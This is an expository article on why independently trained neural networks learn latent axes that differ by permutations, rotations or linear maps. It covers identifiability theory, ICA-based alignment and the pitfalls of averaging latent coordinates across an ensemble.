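# Aligning Latent Coordinates Across Independently Trained Models

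## Why do two networks trained on the same data end up with different latent axes?

A neural network computes its output in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The lists between the input and the output are the network's internal representations of the input, and each number in them is a latent coordinate. A list of d latent coordinates represents the input as a point in a d-dimensional latent space, and each coordinate is the point's position along one latent axis.

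An autoencoder's encoder maps an input, such as an image of several hundred pixels, to a few latent coordinates. Its decoder uses those coordinates to reconstruct the image, and training adjusts both parts until the reconstruction error is small. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) compares such models by giving each the same inputs and collecting the latent coordinates in a representation matrix X, with one row per input and one column per coordinate.

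A network's weights start at random values, and its training examples usually arrive in random order. A single number, the seed, determines both. Researchers often train one architecture on one dataset under several seeds, which produces an ensemble of networks, called members. Averaging the members' predictions tends to improve accuracy, and the spread of the predictions gives a rough measure of uncertainty. But averaging latent coordinate 3 over ten members and drawing an error bar around it makes sense only if that coordinate carries the same information in all ten, and nothing in ordinary training ensures that it does.

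Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative Representations Enable Zero-Shot Latent Space Communication*, trained an autoencoder with two latent coordinates several times from scratch on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The images' coordinates differed from run to run, but the distances between images stayed about the same. Each run's latent space was approximately a rotated or mirrored copy of another's.

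### Changes of axes that cancel out

The data influence training only through the network's outputs, so if two settings of the weights produce the same output for every input, no amount of data can favour one over the other. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys the changes to the weights that leave every output the same. Many of them change the latent axes in one layer and compensate in the next.

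Reordering is the simplest case. Take a network with one hidden layer,

y = W₂ σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂,

where x is the input, W₁ and W₂ are matrices of weights, b₁ and b₂ are constant offsets, and σ is a nonlinear function that acts on each hidden unit separately. Let P be a permutation matrix, which puts the entries of a list in a new order. Replace W₁ by PW₁, b₁ by Pb₁ and W₂ by W₂P⁻¹. Because σ treats every entry alike, it makes no difference whether the reordering comes before or after it: σ(Pz) = Pσ(z). Hence

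W₂P⁻¹ σ(PW₁x + Pb₁) = W₂P⁻¹P σ(W₁x + b₁) = W₂ σ(W₁x + b₁).

Reordering the units in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the network's output. A layer of d units has d! such orderings (*Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, 2026), or 3,628,800 for ten units. Some nonlinear functions also allow other changes that preserve the output. For example, since tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), a tanh unit can change sign if its outgoing weights change sign too.

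The random seed determines the order in which a network's hidden units end up. Before training, the units are interchangeable because their weights all come from the same random distribution. If the same starting weights were assigned to the units in a different order, ordinary gradient training would produce the same final weights in that new order, so a unit's index is set by chance.

A rotation does not usually cancel in this way, because σ acts on each coordinate separately. For example, applying ReLU, max(0, z), to the point (1, −1) gives (1, 0), and rotating that by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71). Rotating first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged. The two results differ, so the next layer cannot undo the rotation just by rotating the space back.

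The latent axes can vary much more when no nonlinear function separates two layers. Suppose that an encoder ends in a linear layer and that its d-dimensional output z enters the decoder only through a product Wz. For any invertible d × d matrix G, the encoder could output Gz and the decoder could use WG⁻¹ without changing the result, because WG⁻¹Gz = Wz. G may rotate the latent space, stretch it along one direction or shear it. *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (Kunin, Bloom and colleagues, 2019) describes this effect in linear autoencoders, where the encoder and decoder are single matrices. Without a penalty on the weights, the model finds the d-dimensional subspace that holds the most variance in the data, but no particular axes within it. A penalty on the squared weights restricts G to orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect the space without stretching it.

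Variational autoencoders (VAEs), which scientists use widely to compress images and spectra, restrict the latent space by other means. The encoder outputs a small cloud of probability for each input instead of a point, and the loss contains a second term that grows as these clouds depart from a fixed prior distribution, normally the standard normal. Kalinin (2026), in *The structure of variational autoencoder latent spaces and its consequences for representation*, points out that a linear change of the latent space leaves the reconstruction alone, since the adjoining layers absorb it, but alters the prior term. Stretching therefore has a cost. Rotation has none. The standard normal density,

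p(z) = (2π)^(−d/2) exp(−‖z‖²/2),

depends on z only through its length ‖z‖, which no rotation changes. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, show that the VAE's objective keeps its value when the encoder's output turns by any rotation and the decoder first turns it back. Giving the prior term more weight does not help, because the rotational freedom persists in that variant too, as *Disentangling Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* (2018) demonstrates.

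To see what a rotation does to meaning, Rolínek and colleagues imagine a model of faces whose three coordinates stand for the direction of the face, the brightness of the skin and the length of the hair. After one particular rotation, the first coordinate is 0.75 times direction plus 0.25 times brightness plus 0.61 times hair length. The rotated code reconstructs faces equally well, yet none of its coordinates has a simple meaning any more. (Most VAEs in use allow only clouds that line up with the axes, and this restriction breaks the exact symmetry.)

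Large models combine several of these freedoms. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) sorts the parts of a transformer, the architecture of most language models, by the maps each part allows. In the feed-forward layers, hidden units can trade places. Inside an attention head, only the product of the query and key weights matters, so an invertible matrix applied to one and cancelled in the other leaves the head's output unchanged. The residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its result, can be rotated as a whole. *SliceGPT* (2024), a method for compressing language models, relies on this freedom to rotate. Between layers the stream passes through a normalisation, commonly RMSNorm, which divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries. That divisor depends only on the vector's length, so rotating the vector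 before normalising it and reversing the rotation afterwards gives the same result as normalising alone. The older LayerNorm first subtracts the mean of the entries, which singles out one direction, but engineers can move that step into the neighbouring weights.

### The ladder of maps

A representation is identified up to a class of maps when training determines it except for an unknown map from that class. Four classes come up often in work on alignment, and each contains the ones above it in the table.

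| Class of maps | What it does to the axes | Where it arises | What it preserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed permutation | Reorders them and may flip signs | Hidden tanh units | The values on each axis, up to order and sign |
| Orthogonal | Rotates them, possibly with a reflection | Standard normal prior; residual stream | Distances and angles between inputs |
| Invertible linear | Also stretches and shears | A linear layer on either side | Straight lines; whatever a linear readout can extract |
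| Smooth invertible | Bends the space | Flexible nonlinear encoder and decoder | Which inputs have distinct codes |

The further down the table a class of maps is, the more information is needed to align two models. With ten coordinates, there are about 3.7 billion signed permutations, while an orthogonal map has 45 continuous degrees of freedom and an invertible linear map has 100. No fixed number of parameters can describe every smooth map.

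The smooth class arises by the same cancellation as the others. If φ is any smooth map with a smooth inverse, an encoder that outputs φ(z) and a decoder that first applies φ⁻¹ give the same reconstructions as the original pair. Even a standard normal prior does not rule out all of these maps. For example, rotating each point of the plane about the origin by an angle that depends on its distance from the origin preserves the normal distribution, because each ring of points maps onto itself. But the rotation turns a straight line through the origin into a spiral and changes many of the distances between points.

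Since max(0, cz) = c·max(0, z) for any positive c, multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by c and dividing its outgoing weights by c leaves the network's output unchanged. The unit's axis stays recognisable, but the distances between inputs in the latent space change, so matching the axes of two networks does not by itself guarantee that the distances match.

The ladder describes which models are equivalent as functions, but training need not be equally likely to produce each of them. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) argues against treating all invertible linear maps alike because stretching the inputs or activations changes how a network trains, even where a later layer could undo the stretch. The ambiguity between two runs can therefore be smaller than the architecture permits, and under some conditions on the data and the model, training fixes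 the axes themselves.

### Four inputs in three models

In a small example, member A of an ensemble has two latent coordinates and places four inputs at (2, 0), (0, 1), (−2, 0) and (0, −1). Member B's latent space is A's rotated 90 degrees anticlockwise, which sends each point (u, v) to (−v, u). Member C's is A's rotated 45 degrees. The decoders of B and C undo the rotation before applying A's decoder, so all three members give identical outputs.

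| Input | A | B | C | Average of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | (1.41, 1.41) | (1, 1) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (−0.71, 0.71) | (−0.5, 0.5) |
| 3 | (−2, 0) | (0, −2) | (−1.41, −1.41) | (−1, −1) |
| 4 | (0, −1) | (1, 0) | (0.71, −0.71) | (0.5, −0.5) |

Every pair of inputs is the same distance apart in A as in B. Inputs 1 and 3 are 4 apart, inputs 2 and 4 are 2 apart, and each of the other four pairs is √5 (about 2.24) apart.

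The first coordinates, however, appear unrelated. They are 2, 0, −2, 0 in A and 0, −1, 0, 1 in B. Both lists have mean zero, and the sum of their products is 2·0 + 0·(−1) + (−2)·0 + 0·1 = 0, so their correlation is exactly 0. The second coordinates also have correlation 0. Anyone who compared the two models index by index would conclude that they had learned different things. In fact A's first coordinate is B's second, and A's second is B's first with the sign reversed: a signed permutation turns one model into the other. (No signed permutation turns A into C.)

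The last column of the table shows the average of A's and B's raw coordinates. Inputs 1 and 3 are now 2.83 apart instead of 4, and inputs 2 and 4 are 1.41 apart instead of 2, so the averaged cloud is about 29 per cent too small. Its long axis also lies in a direction that neither model uses. If either model's decoder were given the averaged code for input 1, (1, 1), it would start from a point where that model places none of the four inputs.

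More generally, averaging a cloud with a copy of itself turned by an angle θ multiplies its size by cos(θ/2), so at 180 degrees the cloud collapses to the origin. Adding more copies does not solve the problem. Four copies turned by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees also average to the origin for every input. Averaging normally removes noise, but these copies contain none, so it removes only signal.

### What an ensemble can share without alignment

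*Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) states that if a quantity changes when the weights change but the network's function does not, it reflects that particular choice of weights and not what the network has learned.

Predictions and reconstruction errors pass this test, as do averages and error bars computed from either. The outputs of different members share a coordinate frame because the task defines it. Klabunde and colleagues observe that in classifiers, a given output column stands for the same class in every model. Similarly, pixel 40 of a reconstruction is the same image location in every member.

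If the members differ only by orthogonal maps, distances between inputs are the same in every member, and so is anything that depends only on those distances, such as nearest neighbours or the total variance of the cloud (2.5 in A, B and C). That condition needs checking, because Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) prove in *From Plato to Aristotle* that two linear autoencoders trained by idealised gradient descent from independent random starts will almost surely produce different relative distances, however much data they are trained on. Weight decay, the penalty on squared weights that Kunin and colleagues study, makes the distances agree.

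Distances and similarities between inputs can differ more across networks when hidden layers have more units than the task requires. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) built ReLU networks that compute the same function of two variables, but whose hidden layers have nearly uncorrelated tables of similarities between inputs. This can happen because a surplus unit whose outgoing weights are zero has no effect on the output, but its activity still counts in every similarity and distance. The near-agreement of distances that Moschella and colleagues saw in a two-coordinate bottleneck therefore may not hold in a wide hidden layer.

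Any quantity that depends on individual axes fails the test. In the four-point example, the first coordinate of input 1 is 2 in A and 0 in B. An ensemble summary would be 1 ± 1, which would suggest uncertainty about an input on which the two models agree completely. The variance along the first axis is 2 in A, 0.5 in B and 1.25 in C. The two coordinates are uncorrelated in A but have a correlation of 0.6 in C, so even whether two latent factors vary together can depend on the seed.

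Axis labels also may not transfer between models. Suppose a researcher moves along A's first axis, sees the output change from input 1 to input 3, and names the axis "temperature". B's first axis runs between inputs 4 and 2, so the label is wrong there. Kalinin warns that even within a single VAE the coordinates are not automatically physical variables, so a researcher needs evidence for a label in the original model before applying it to another.

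The same problem can arise without random seeds or artificial neural networks. Dabagia, Kording and Dyer (2022) describe it in recordings of brain activity in *Comparing high-dimensional neural recordings by aligning their low-dimensional latent representations*. Neuroscientists often compress such recordings with principal component analysis (PCA), which has no random start and ranks its axes by variance. When two patterns of activity are about equally strong, a slight change in a few neurons can swap their ranks. In a five-neuron example, Dabagia and colleagues raised the baseline firing of one neuron in one case and replaced another neuron's activity with noise in a second. Both times the latent space kept its structure but was transformed, and the points lined up with the original only after alignment.

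## What does theory say training can determine about the axes?

Statisticians call a model identifiable if different settings of its parameters always produce different distributions of data. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, illustrate the idea with coin tosses. If the only parameter is the probability of heads, enough tosses reveal it. Suppose instead that a computer draws a number from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and shows heads unless the number is negative. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ, so no number of tosses can distinguish μ = 1, σ = 2 from μ = 2, σ = 4.

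A network's latent coordinates resemble μ and σ. Identifiability theorems establish which class of maps remains unknown under given assumptions about the data and the model. Most of these theorems assume unlimited data and training that reaches the lowest possible loss.

### Why independence is not enough

One way to choose axes is to require that the coordinates be statistically independent. This works when the data are a linear mixture, x = As, where s is a list of n independent hidden sources and A is an invertible n × n matrix. The sources must not be normally distributed, because rotating standard normal sources does not change the distribution of the data. With ten variables, A has 100 entries but there are only 55 variances and covariances, and the difference of 45 is the number of degrees of freedom of a rotation in ten dimensions.

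Independent component analysis (ICA) uses information beyond the covariances. For example, two independent sources with uniform distributions fill a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees leaves the coordinates uncorrelated but no longer independent, because when one is at its extreme, at a corner of the square, the other must be zero. ICA finds the original axes by looking for directions along which the data are least normal. Comon proved in 1994 that this recovers the sources up to order and scale if at most one of them is normal, a result restated in *Probing the Robustness of Independent Mechanism Analysis for Representation Learning* (2022).

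The guarantee disappears if the mixture can be any smooth invertible function, x = f(s). A construction that Darmois published in the early 1950s turns any two continuous variables into independent ones:

y₁ = P(X₁ ≤ x₁), y₂ = P(X₂ ≤ x₂ | X₁ = x₁).

If x₁ is a person's height and x₂ is their weight, then y₁ is their height percentile and y₂ is their weight percentile among people of the same height. At every height, y₂ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so y₁ and y₂ are independent. Starting with weight gives a different pair of independent coordinates, and neither pair has to correspond to the causes of height and weight, such as diet or genes. With more variables, each new coordinate is a variable's percentile among people with the same values of all the earlier variables.

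Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998), in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis*, showed that nonlinear ICA always has infinitely many solutions if nothing restricts the mixing function. They published a fuller treatment in 1999. As *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) summarises it, the proof starts from Darmois's coordinates, which fill a unit cube evenly, and rearranges the cube by any map that preserves volume. The new coordinates are also uniform and independent. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) points out the absurd consequence that any observed variable could count as one of the hidden sources if independence were the only test.

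Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a related result about disentanglement, the aim of giving each underlying factor in the data its own latent coordinate. For any latent variables z with independent coordinates, infinitely many invertible maps f give f(z) exactly the same distribution as z, yet make every coordinate of f(z) depend on every coordinate of z. One such map replaces each coordinate by its percentile and then by the standard normal value at that percentile. This produces a standard normal distribution, which rotation leaves unchanged. The map then applies a rotation that mixes all the axes and reverses the first two steps. Since a decoder can begin by undoing f, a method that uses only the data cannot determine which set of coordinates is the true one.

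This theorem covers arbitrary data, but *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that real data may have structure that leads some models to the right axes anyway. Locatello and colleagues looked for this effect by training more than 12,000 VAEs with ten latent coordinates. They used six methods designed to encourage disentanglement, six strengths of each method's penalty, seven datasets and 50 seeds. On average, the choice of method explained 37 per cent of the variance in disentanglement scores, and method and strength together explained 59 per cent. The remaining 41 per cent came from the seed. The scores measure how well the latent axes line up with the true factors, so this much variation implies that different seeds often produced different axes.

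The penalties made the coordinates of random samples from the encoder's probability distributions less correlated, as intended. But researchers normally use the means of these distributions as the representation, and for most methods the coordinates of the means became more correlated as the penalty increased.

### What an observed label adds

An additional observed variable u, such as a class label or the time of a recording, can restore identifiability. This assumes that the sources are independent once u is known and that their distributions change with u. Suppose two normal sources both have variance 1 in the first half of a recording, but variances 4 and 1 in the second half. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees leaves the distribution in the first half unchanged, but in the second half it produces coordinates with a correlation of 0.6, which violates the independence assumption. The same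 axes must work for every value of u, so each new value can rule out more false solutions.

*Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* describes two results of this kind by Hyvärinen and Morioka. Their 2016 result used the segment of a time series as the auxiliary variable u, and their 2017 result used the previous time point. In 2020, Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues extended the approach to VAEs by making the prior distribution of the latent coordinates depend on u. If u changes the sources in sufficiently varied ways, only the order of the coordinates and a separate transformation of each one remain unknown. Two ensemble members could then have matching axes but different scales along them, so each axis would still need to be corrected before averaging their values.

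### The layer that feeds a softmax

Classifiers and language models usually end in a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities:

p(y|x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)).

Here f(x) is the list of M latent coordinates in the last hidden layer, g(y) is a list of M weights for the label or word y, and the sum runs over all possible labels y′. In *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) proved that the probabilities determine f up to an invertible linear map.

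The proof is short. Suppose that a second model, with functions f* and g*, gives the same probabilities for every input. Dividing the probability of label y₁ by that of a reference label y₀ cancels the sum in the denominator, and taking logarithms leaves

(g(y₁) − g(y₀))·f(x) = (g*(y₁) − g*(y₀))·f*(x).

Both sides equal the log of the ratio p(y₁|x)/p(y₀|x). Now repeat this for M different labels and make the differences of weights the columns of two M × M matrices, L and L*. The M equations become

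Lᵀf(x) = L*ᵀf*(x), and so f(x) = Af*(x) with A = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L*ᵀ.

The matrix A does not depend on x, so a single linear map relates the two representations for all inputs. The log-ratios are coordinates that both models share, and each model's last layer is a linear transformation of them.

The matrices must be invertible, which requires at least M + 1 labels whose weights vary in enough directions. Roeder and colleagues call this the diversity condition. Language models meet it easily. GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000 possible next tokens and roughly a thousand coordinates. A classifier with ten classes and 512 coordinates in its last layer cannot meet it, because its labels supply only nine independent differences. Its probabilities therefore don't constrain the other 503 directions.

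The theorem requires no assumption about how the data arose, and f can be as nonlinear as the network allows. But individual coordinates and distances can both differ between two models.

To test the theorem on finite data, Roeder and colleagues used canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds linear combinations of each model's coordinates that correlate as strongly as possible with combinations of the other's. In a simulation with 18 classes and two latent coordinates, the average correlation approached its maximum after about 4,000 training steps. For image models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, correlations rose with the amount of data and with the number of hidden units, which ranged from 64 to 8,192. They also compared four published sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. The last layers correlated much more strongly with each other than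 three earlier layers did. The theorem would suggest this result, although it does not strictly cover models of different widths.

### When outputs only nearly agree

No two training runs produce exactly equal probabilities. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that two softmax models can have almost the same output distributions but representations that no linear map relates. The paper measures the difference in outputs by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities, weighting each label by its probability under the first model.

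In this construction, the label vectors g(y) all have the same length ρ, and the inputs of each class cluster around their label's vector. A second model assigns the same vectors to different labels and moves each cluster with its label. Each input keeps its angle to the correct label's vector, so both models classify equally well, but different clusters are now next to each other. For some reassignments, no linear map turns one arrangement into the other. As ρ grows, both models assign less probability to every wrong label. In a simulation, raising ρ from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence between the models' output distributions from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the average canonical correlation between their representations stayed at about 0.001 or less.

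This can happen because Roeder and colleagues' derivation recovers the representation from log-ratios between labels, including very unlikely ones, to which the KL divergence gives almost no weight. Suppose one model gives three labels probabilities of 0.999, 0.0009 and 0.0001, and another swaps the last two. The KL divergence is only about 0.002, yet the log-ratio of the second label to the third changes from 2.2 to −2.2. Similarly low losses are therefore poor evidence that two members have linearly related representations.

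Nielsen and colleagues saw clusters change places in real training too. They trained classifiers with two latent coordinates on CIFAR-10. In one run the trucks lay between the automobiles and the ships, and in another they lay between the automobiles and the horses. The two models had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18 but an average canonical correlation of only 0.55. This pair shows that models can perform equally well with different representations, but it doesn't show the more extreme case in the theorem, because the KL divergence between them was about 1.1, which is not small.

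Two models' representations are also close if their log-probabilities agree for unlikely labels as well as likely ones. Nielsen and colleagues define a log-likelihood variance distance to measure this agreement. For each label, they rescale both models' log-probabilities, take the difference and compute how much it varies across inputs. They make the corresponding calculation for each input across labels, and the largest variation essentially determines the distance. If the distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity of the representations, allowing for the linear ambiguity, is at most 2Mε, where 0 means a perfect match.

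This bound is informative only if ε is below 1/(2M). That threshold is 0.25 for two coordinates but about 0.00065 for 768, and even the two-coordinate CIFAR-10 models were too far apart to meet it. The distance may still be useful when the bound is uninformative. In a simulated classification task with up to twenty seeds per setting, Nielsen and colleagues found that widening the networks from 16 to 256 units reduced both the average distance between them and its spread. Their representations also became more similar.

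### Inner layers and autoencoders

The softmax theorem does not apply to an autoencoder's latent space or to the earlier layers of a classifier, because nonlinear layers separate them from the output. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to these cases. It defines a representation as statistically identifiable if every optimal training run gives the same representation up to a class of maps. Structural identifiability means that the representation also matches the hidden factors that generated the data. Comparing a coordinate across an ensemble requires only statistical identifiability, while calling it "temperature" requires structural identifiability. For example, the VAE result of Khemakhem and colleagues guarantees agreement between models, but it recovers the true factors only if the data arose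 as the model assumes.

Nelson and colleagues also allow for some error. A representation is statistically ε-nearly identifiable up to a class of maps if, for any two optimal encoders f and f*, the class contains a map h such that

‖f(x) − h(f*(x))‖ ≤ ε

for essentially every input x. Because the condition applies to each input, ε limits the worst error and not just the average.

Their first theorem concerns an encoder f followed by later layers g, where the whole network's output is the same for every optimal run. Squared-error training satisfies this, for instance, because one function, the conditional mean, minimises the loss. Suppose that g changes the distance between nearby latent points by a factor of at most 1 + L, up or down. The encoder is then determined up to a rigid map (an orthogonal map plus a shift), with error

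ε = c_D √(2L + L²) Δ,

where Δ is the diameter of the latent cloud and c_D is a constant that depends on the number of latent coordinates, D.

The proof joins two models at their common output. Going forward through one model's g and backward through the other's gives a map T from the first latent space to the second. Each half changes distances by a factor of at most 1 + L, so T changes them by a factor of at most (1 + L)². If L is zero, T preserves all distances and must be rigid. If L is small, an earlier theorem on maps that nearly preserve distances guarantees that T is close to some rigid map. The proof also requires g to be smooth and invertible on its outputs, and the latent points to fill a convex region. Separate clusters, like those that changed places in Nielsen and colleagues' example, don't fill a convex region.

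The theorem is very weak as a numerical guarantee. Nelson and colleagues calculate that c_D is about 18.8 for three latent coordinates. If the later layers distort distances by just 1 per cent, the permitted error is about 2.7 times the diameter of the whole latent cloud, which rules out nothing. The limit falls below one diameter only if the distortion is less than about 0.14 per cent. The theorem is more useful for its qualitative prediction that members whose decoders distort distances less should agree more closely after a rotation.

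Nelson and colleagues also apply the theorem to the earlier layers of classifiers and language models, treating the last hidden layer as the common output. But training determines that layer only up to a linear map. If the layers in between left their input unchanged, L would be zero and the theorem would imply that two models' earlier layers differ by exactly a rotation, whereas Roeder and colleagues' result allows any invertible matrix. It is therefore safer to expect a linear ambiguity in these models' earlier layers too.

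Nelson and colleagues tested the prediction about distortion with autoencoders trained on MNIST digits. Each had two latent coordinates and a three-layer decoder with orthogonal weight matrices. The nonlinear function between layers multiplied negative values by α and left positive values unchanged, so the network was linear at α = 1 and an ordinary ReLU network at α = 0. They trained ten pairs of autoencoders at each of six values of α, discarded 11 of the 60 pairs for poor reconstruction, and found the best rigid map between the latent spaces of each remaining pair. The average error fell towards zero as the decoders' measured distortion did, roughly following the curve that the theorem predicts. However, decoders that distorted distances less also reconstructed the digits less well.

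To check whether the digit classes were swapping positions in the latent space, they repeated the experiment with a separate autoencoder for each digit. The pattern was similar, which suggests that rearranged clusters were not the main source of disagreement between the original models.

### Using ICA to choose the axes

Even a perfect rigid match leaves the axes undetermined. Nelson and colleagues' second theorem deals with this by applying two steps to each model separately. Whitening rescales the latent space so that every direction has variance 1 and no two coordinates are correlated. If two latent spaces differed by an invertible linear map before whitening, they differ only by an orthogonal one afterwards. ICA then picks the axes along which the whitened data are least normal. If the original representations agreed up to a linear map with error ε, the new ones agree up to a signed permutation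 with error

ε′ = Kε + K′ε²,

where K and K′ depend on the latent distribution and on how ICA measures non-normality. These constants become large if some latent direction has very little variance, because whitening magnifies the errors in that direction too.

The theorem assumes that ICA has an optimum that is unique up to reordering and sign changes. The hidden factors do not have to be truly independent. But ICA has little basis for choosing axes if the latent distribution is close to normal in every direction, and a standard normal prior pushes a VAE's latents towards such a distribution.

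In the four-input example, whitening turns the latent clouds of models A, B and C into the corners of squares with different orientations. Along the diagonals of A's square, the coordinates are √2, 0, −√2 and 0. Along its sides they are always 1 or −1, which is further from a normal distribution, so ICA selects axes parallel to the sides.

| Input | First ICA coordinate | Second ICA coordinate |
|---|---|---|
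| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | −1 | 1 |

All three models now give these values, up to order and sign, even though no one compared the models with each other. But these axes are not the ones A started with. If A's first axis really was temperature, each ICA coordinate now mixes temperature with whatever A's second axis represented. The axes are consistent across the ensemble, which is statistical identifiability, but they are not the true axes, which structural identifiability would require.

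A third theorem gives conditions under which the learned axes also match the true factors behind the data. The factors must be independent and not normally distributed, the autoencoder must reconstruct its inputs perfectly, and the process that generated the data must nearly preserve distances. Nelson and colleagues give the example of a white square moving sideways across a black background. Each small step changes the same number of pixels wherever the square is, so distances between images reflect distances moved.

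### How closely trained models match

Nelson and colleagues then measured how well four kinds of map align pairs of existing models. One pair was two training runs of Pythia-160M, a small language model, and another was two runs of ResNet-18, an image classifier. The other two pairs were masked autoencoders, which learn to fill in hidden parts of their inputs, and one of these pairs combined models of different sizes. The permutation column gives the error after the best signed permutation. The rigid column uses Procrustes alignment with an overall change of scale, and the linear column uses an unrestricted least-squares fit. For the last column, they applied ICA to each model and then matched the resulting axes. Every figure is the average distance between corresponding points after alignment, divided by the largest distance between any two points in the latent space.

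| Pair of models | Permutation | Rigid | Linear | ICA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.219 | 0.150 | 0.131 | 0.202 |
| Masked autoencoders, first pair | 0.197 | 0.109 | 0.036 | 0.145 |
| Masked autoencoders, second pair | 0.218 | 0.104 | 0.048 | 0.175 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.382 | 0.206 | 0.175 | 0.312 |

A rigid map reduced the error substantially for every pair, so much of the apparent disagreement between individual axes came from rotation. ICA, which chose the axes without using correspondence between inputs, achieved 25 per cent of that reduction for Pythia, 40 per cent for ResNet-18, and 59 and 38 per cent for the two masked autoencoder pairs. ICA therefore left most of the rotational ambiguity in three of the four pairs.

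Nelson and colleagues fitted the maps and measured their errors on the same representations, taken from the models' training data, which favours the more flexible maps. For a layer of 768 coordinates, a rotation has about 295,000 degrees of freedom and a linear map about 590,000. Every signed permutation is a rigid map and every rigid map is linear, so the errors should fall from the first column to the third even if the extra flexibility fitted only noise.

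The pattern also fits the theory less well than Nelson and colleagues suggest. The language models' linear alignment, which they describe as excellent, has an error of 0.131, about three times that of the masked autoencoders. The error is measured as a fraction of the largest distance in the latent space, so it could be a considerable share of the distance between two typical inputs. The theory guarantees only a linear match for Pythia, yet a linear map barely reduced the error compared with a rigid one. For the masked autoencoders, where a rigid map should nearly suffice, the linear map cut the error by more than half.

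Two further experiments tested whether ICA finds meaningful axes within a single model. Nelson and colleagues trained ordinary autoencoders on four image datasets with known factors, then applied ICA to the latent coordinates. This raised the average score for how far each coordinate represents a single factor from 0.39 to 0.65, compared with 0.59 for a VAE designed for disentanglement. The gain was large on simple computer-generated shapes (0.34 to 0.79) but slight on photographs of a robot arm (0.42 to 0.44). Nelson and colleagues used the known factors to select the best training settings, which would not be possible with unlabelled data.

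The other experiment used a masked autoencoder trained on microscope images of cells. Nelson and colleagues trained classifiers to detect whether a particular gene had been altered, and tested them on laboratory plates not used to train them. The classifiers were built from decision trees, which split on one coordinate at a time, so their results depend on the choice of axes. For all six genes, whitening followed by ICA gave the best results, improving on whitening alone by between 0.004 and 0.025 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Replacing the ICA rotation with a random one made the results worse than whitening alone for five of the six genes, which is evidence that the gain came from the particular axes ICA found.

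## When is it enough to reorder the axes or track them by index?

Index tracking means treating coordinate k of one model as the counterpart of coordinate k of another, either directly or after reordering the axes. It can work only if training determines the axes up to a signed permutation, which is a reordering with possible sign flips. In the networks that Nelson and colleagues compared, the best signed permutation always left more error than the best rotation. However, most VAEs encode each input as a Gaussian with diagonal covariance, and this restriction can determine the directions of the axes.

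Such a cloud has a mean μ and a diagonal covariance matrix Σ. *What Makes a Latent Space Shared?* (2026), a study of VAEs for motion data, analyzes the effect of applying a signed permutation P to the latent coordinates. The mean becomes Pμ, the covariance becomes PΣPᵀ, and the decoder undoes P. PΣPᵀ is still diagonal, so the encoder can produce it. Neither the reconstruction nor the prior term changes.

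Most rotations turn an elongated cloud into one that a diagonal encoder cannot represent. For example, rotating a cloud with variances 1 and 0.04 by 45 degrees gives it a variance of 0.52 along each axis and a covariance of 0.48, which a diagonal encoder cannot encode. Rotating a round cloud leaves it unchanged. Training a VAE can therefore produce particular axes, in an arbitrary order, if its clouds are much wider along some axes than along others.

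### Comparing equal indices

If every member learns the same d axes but in a random order, two members have on average exactly one axis at the same index, whatever the value of d. With 20 coordinates, comparing by index therefore pairs the wrong axes about 19 times out of 20, and the remaining pair has an even chance of having opposite signs. Lang, Rahman and Liu (2026) call this problem label switching in *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* and warn that combining runs without correcting it gives misleading results.

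Comparing coordinates by index is safe only if something other than chance fixes their order. For a classifier's outputs, the list of classes fixes it. Some training methods also impose an order on the latent axes.

### Sorting by a score

Sorting gives each axis a score that does not depend on its index, then renumbers the axes from the highest score to the lowest. Variance is the simplest choice. For a VAE, another is the KL divergence between an input's cloud and the standard normal prior, averaged over inputs. For one coordinate with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the divergence is

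½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²),

which is zero if the cloud equals the prior and so carries no information about the input. Do and Tran (2019), in *Theory and Evaluation Metrics for Learning Disentangled Representations*, score each axis by its informativeness, the mutual information between the input x and the coordinate zᵢ:

I(x, zᵢ) = H(zᵢ) − H(zᵢ|x).

H is entropy, which measures how unpredictable a value is. An axis scores highly if its values vary widely over the dataset but hardly at all for any one input.

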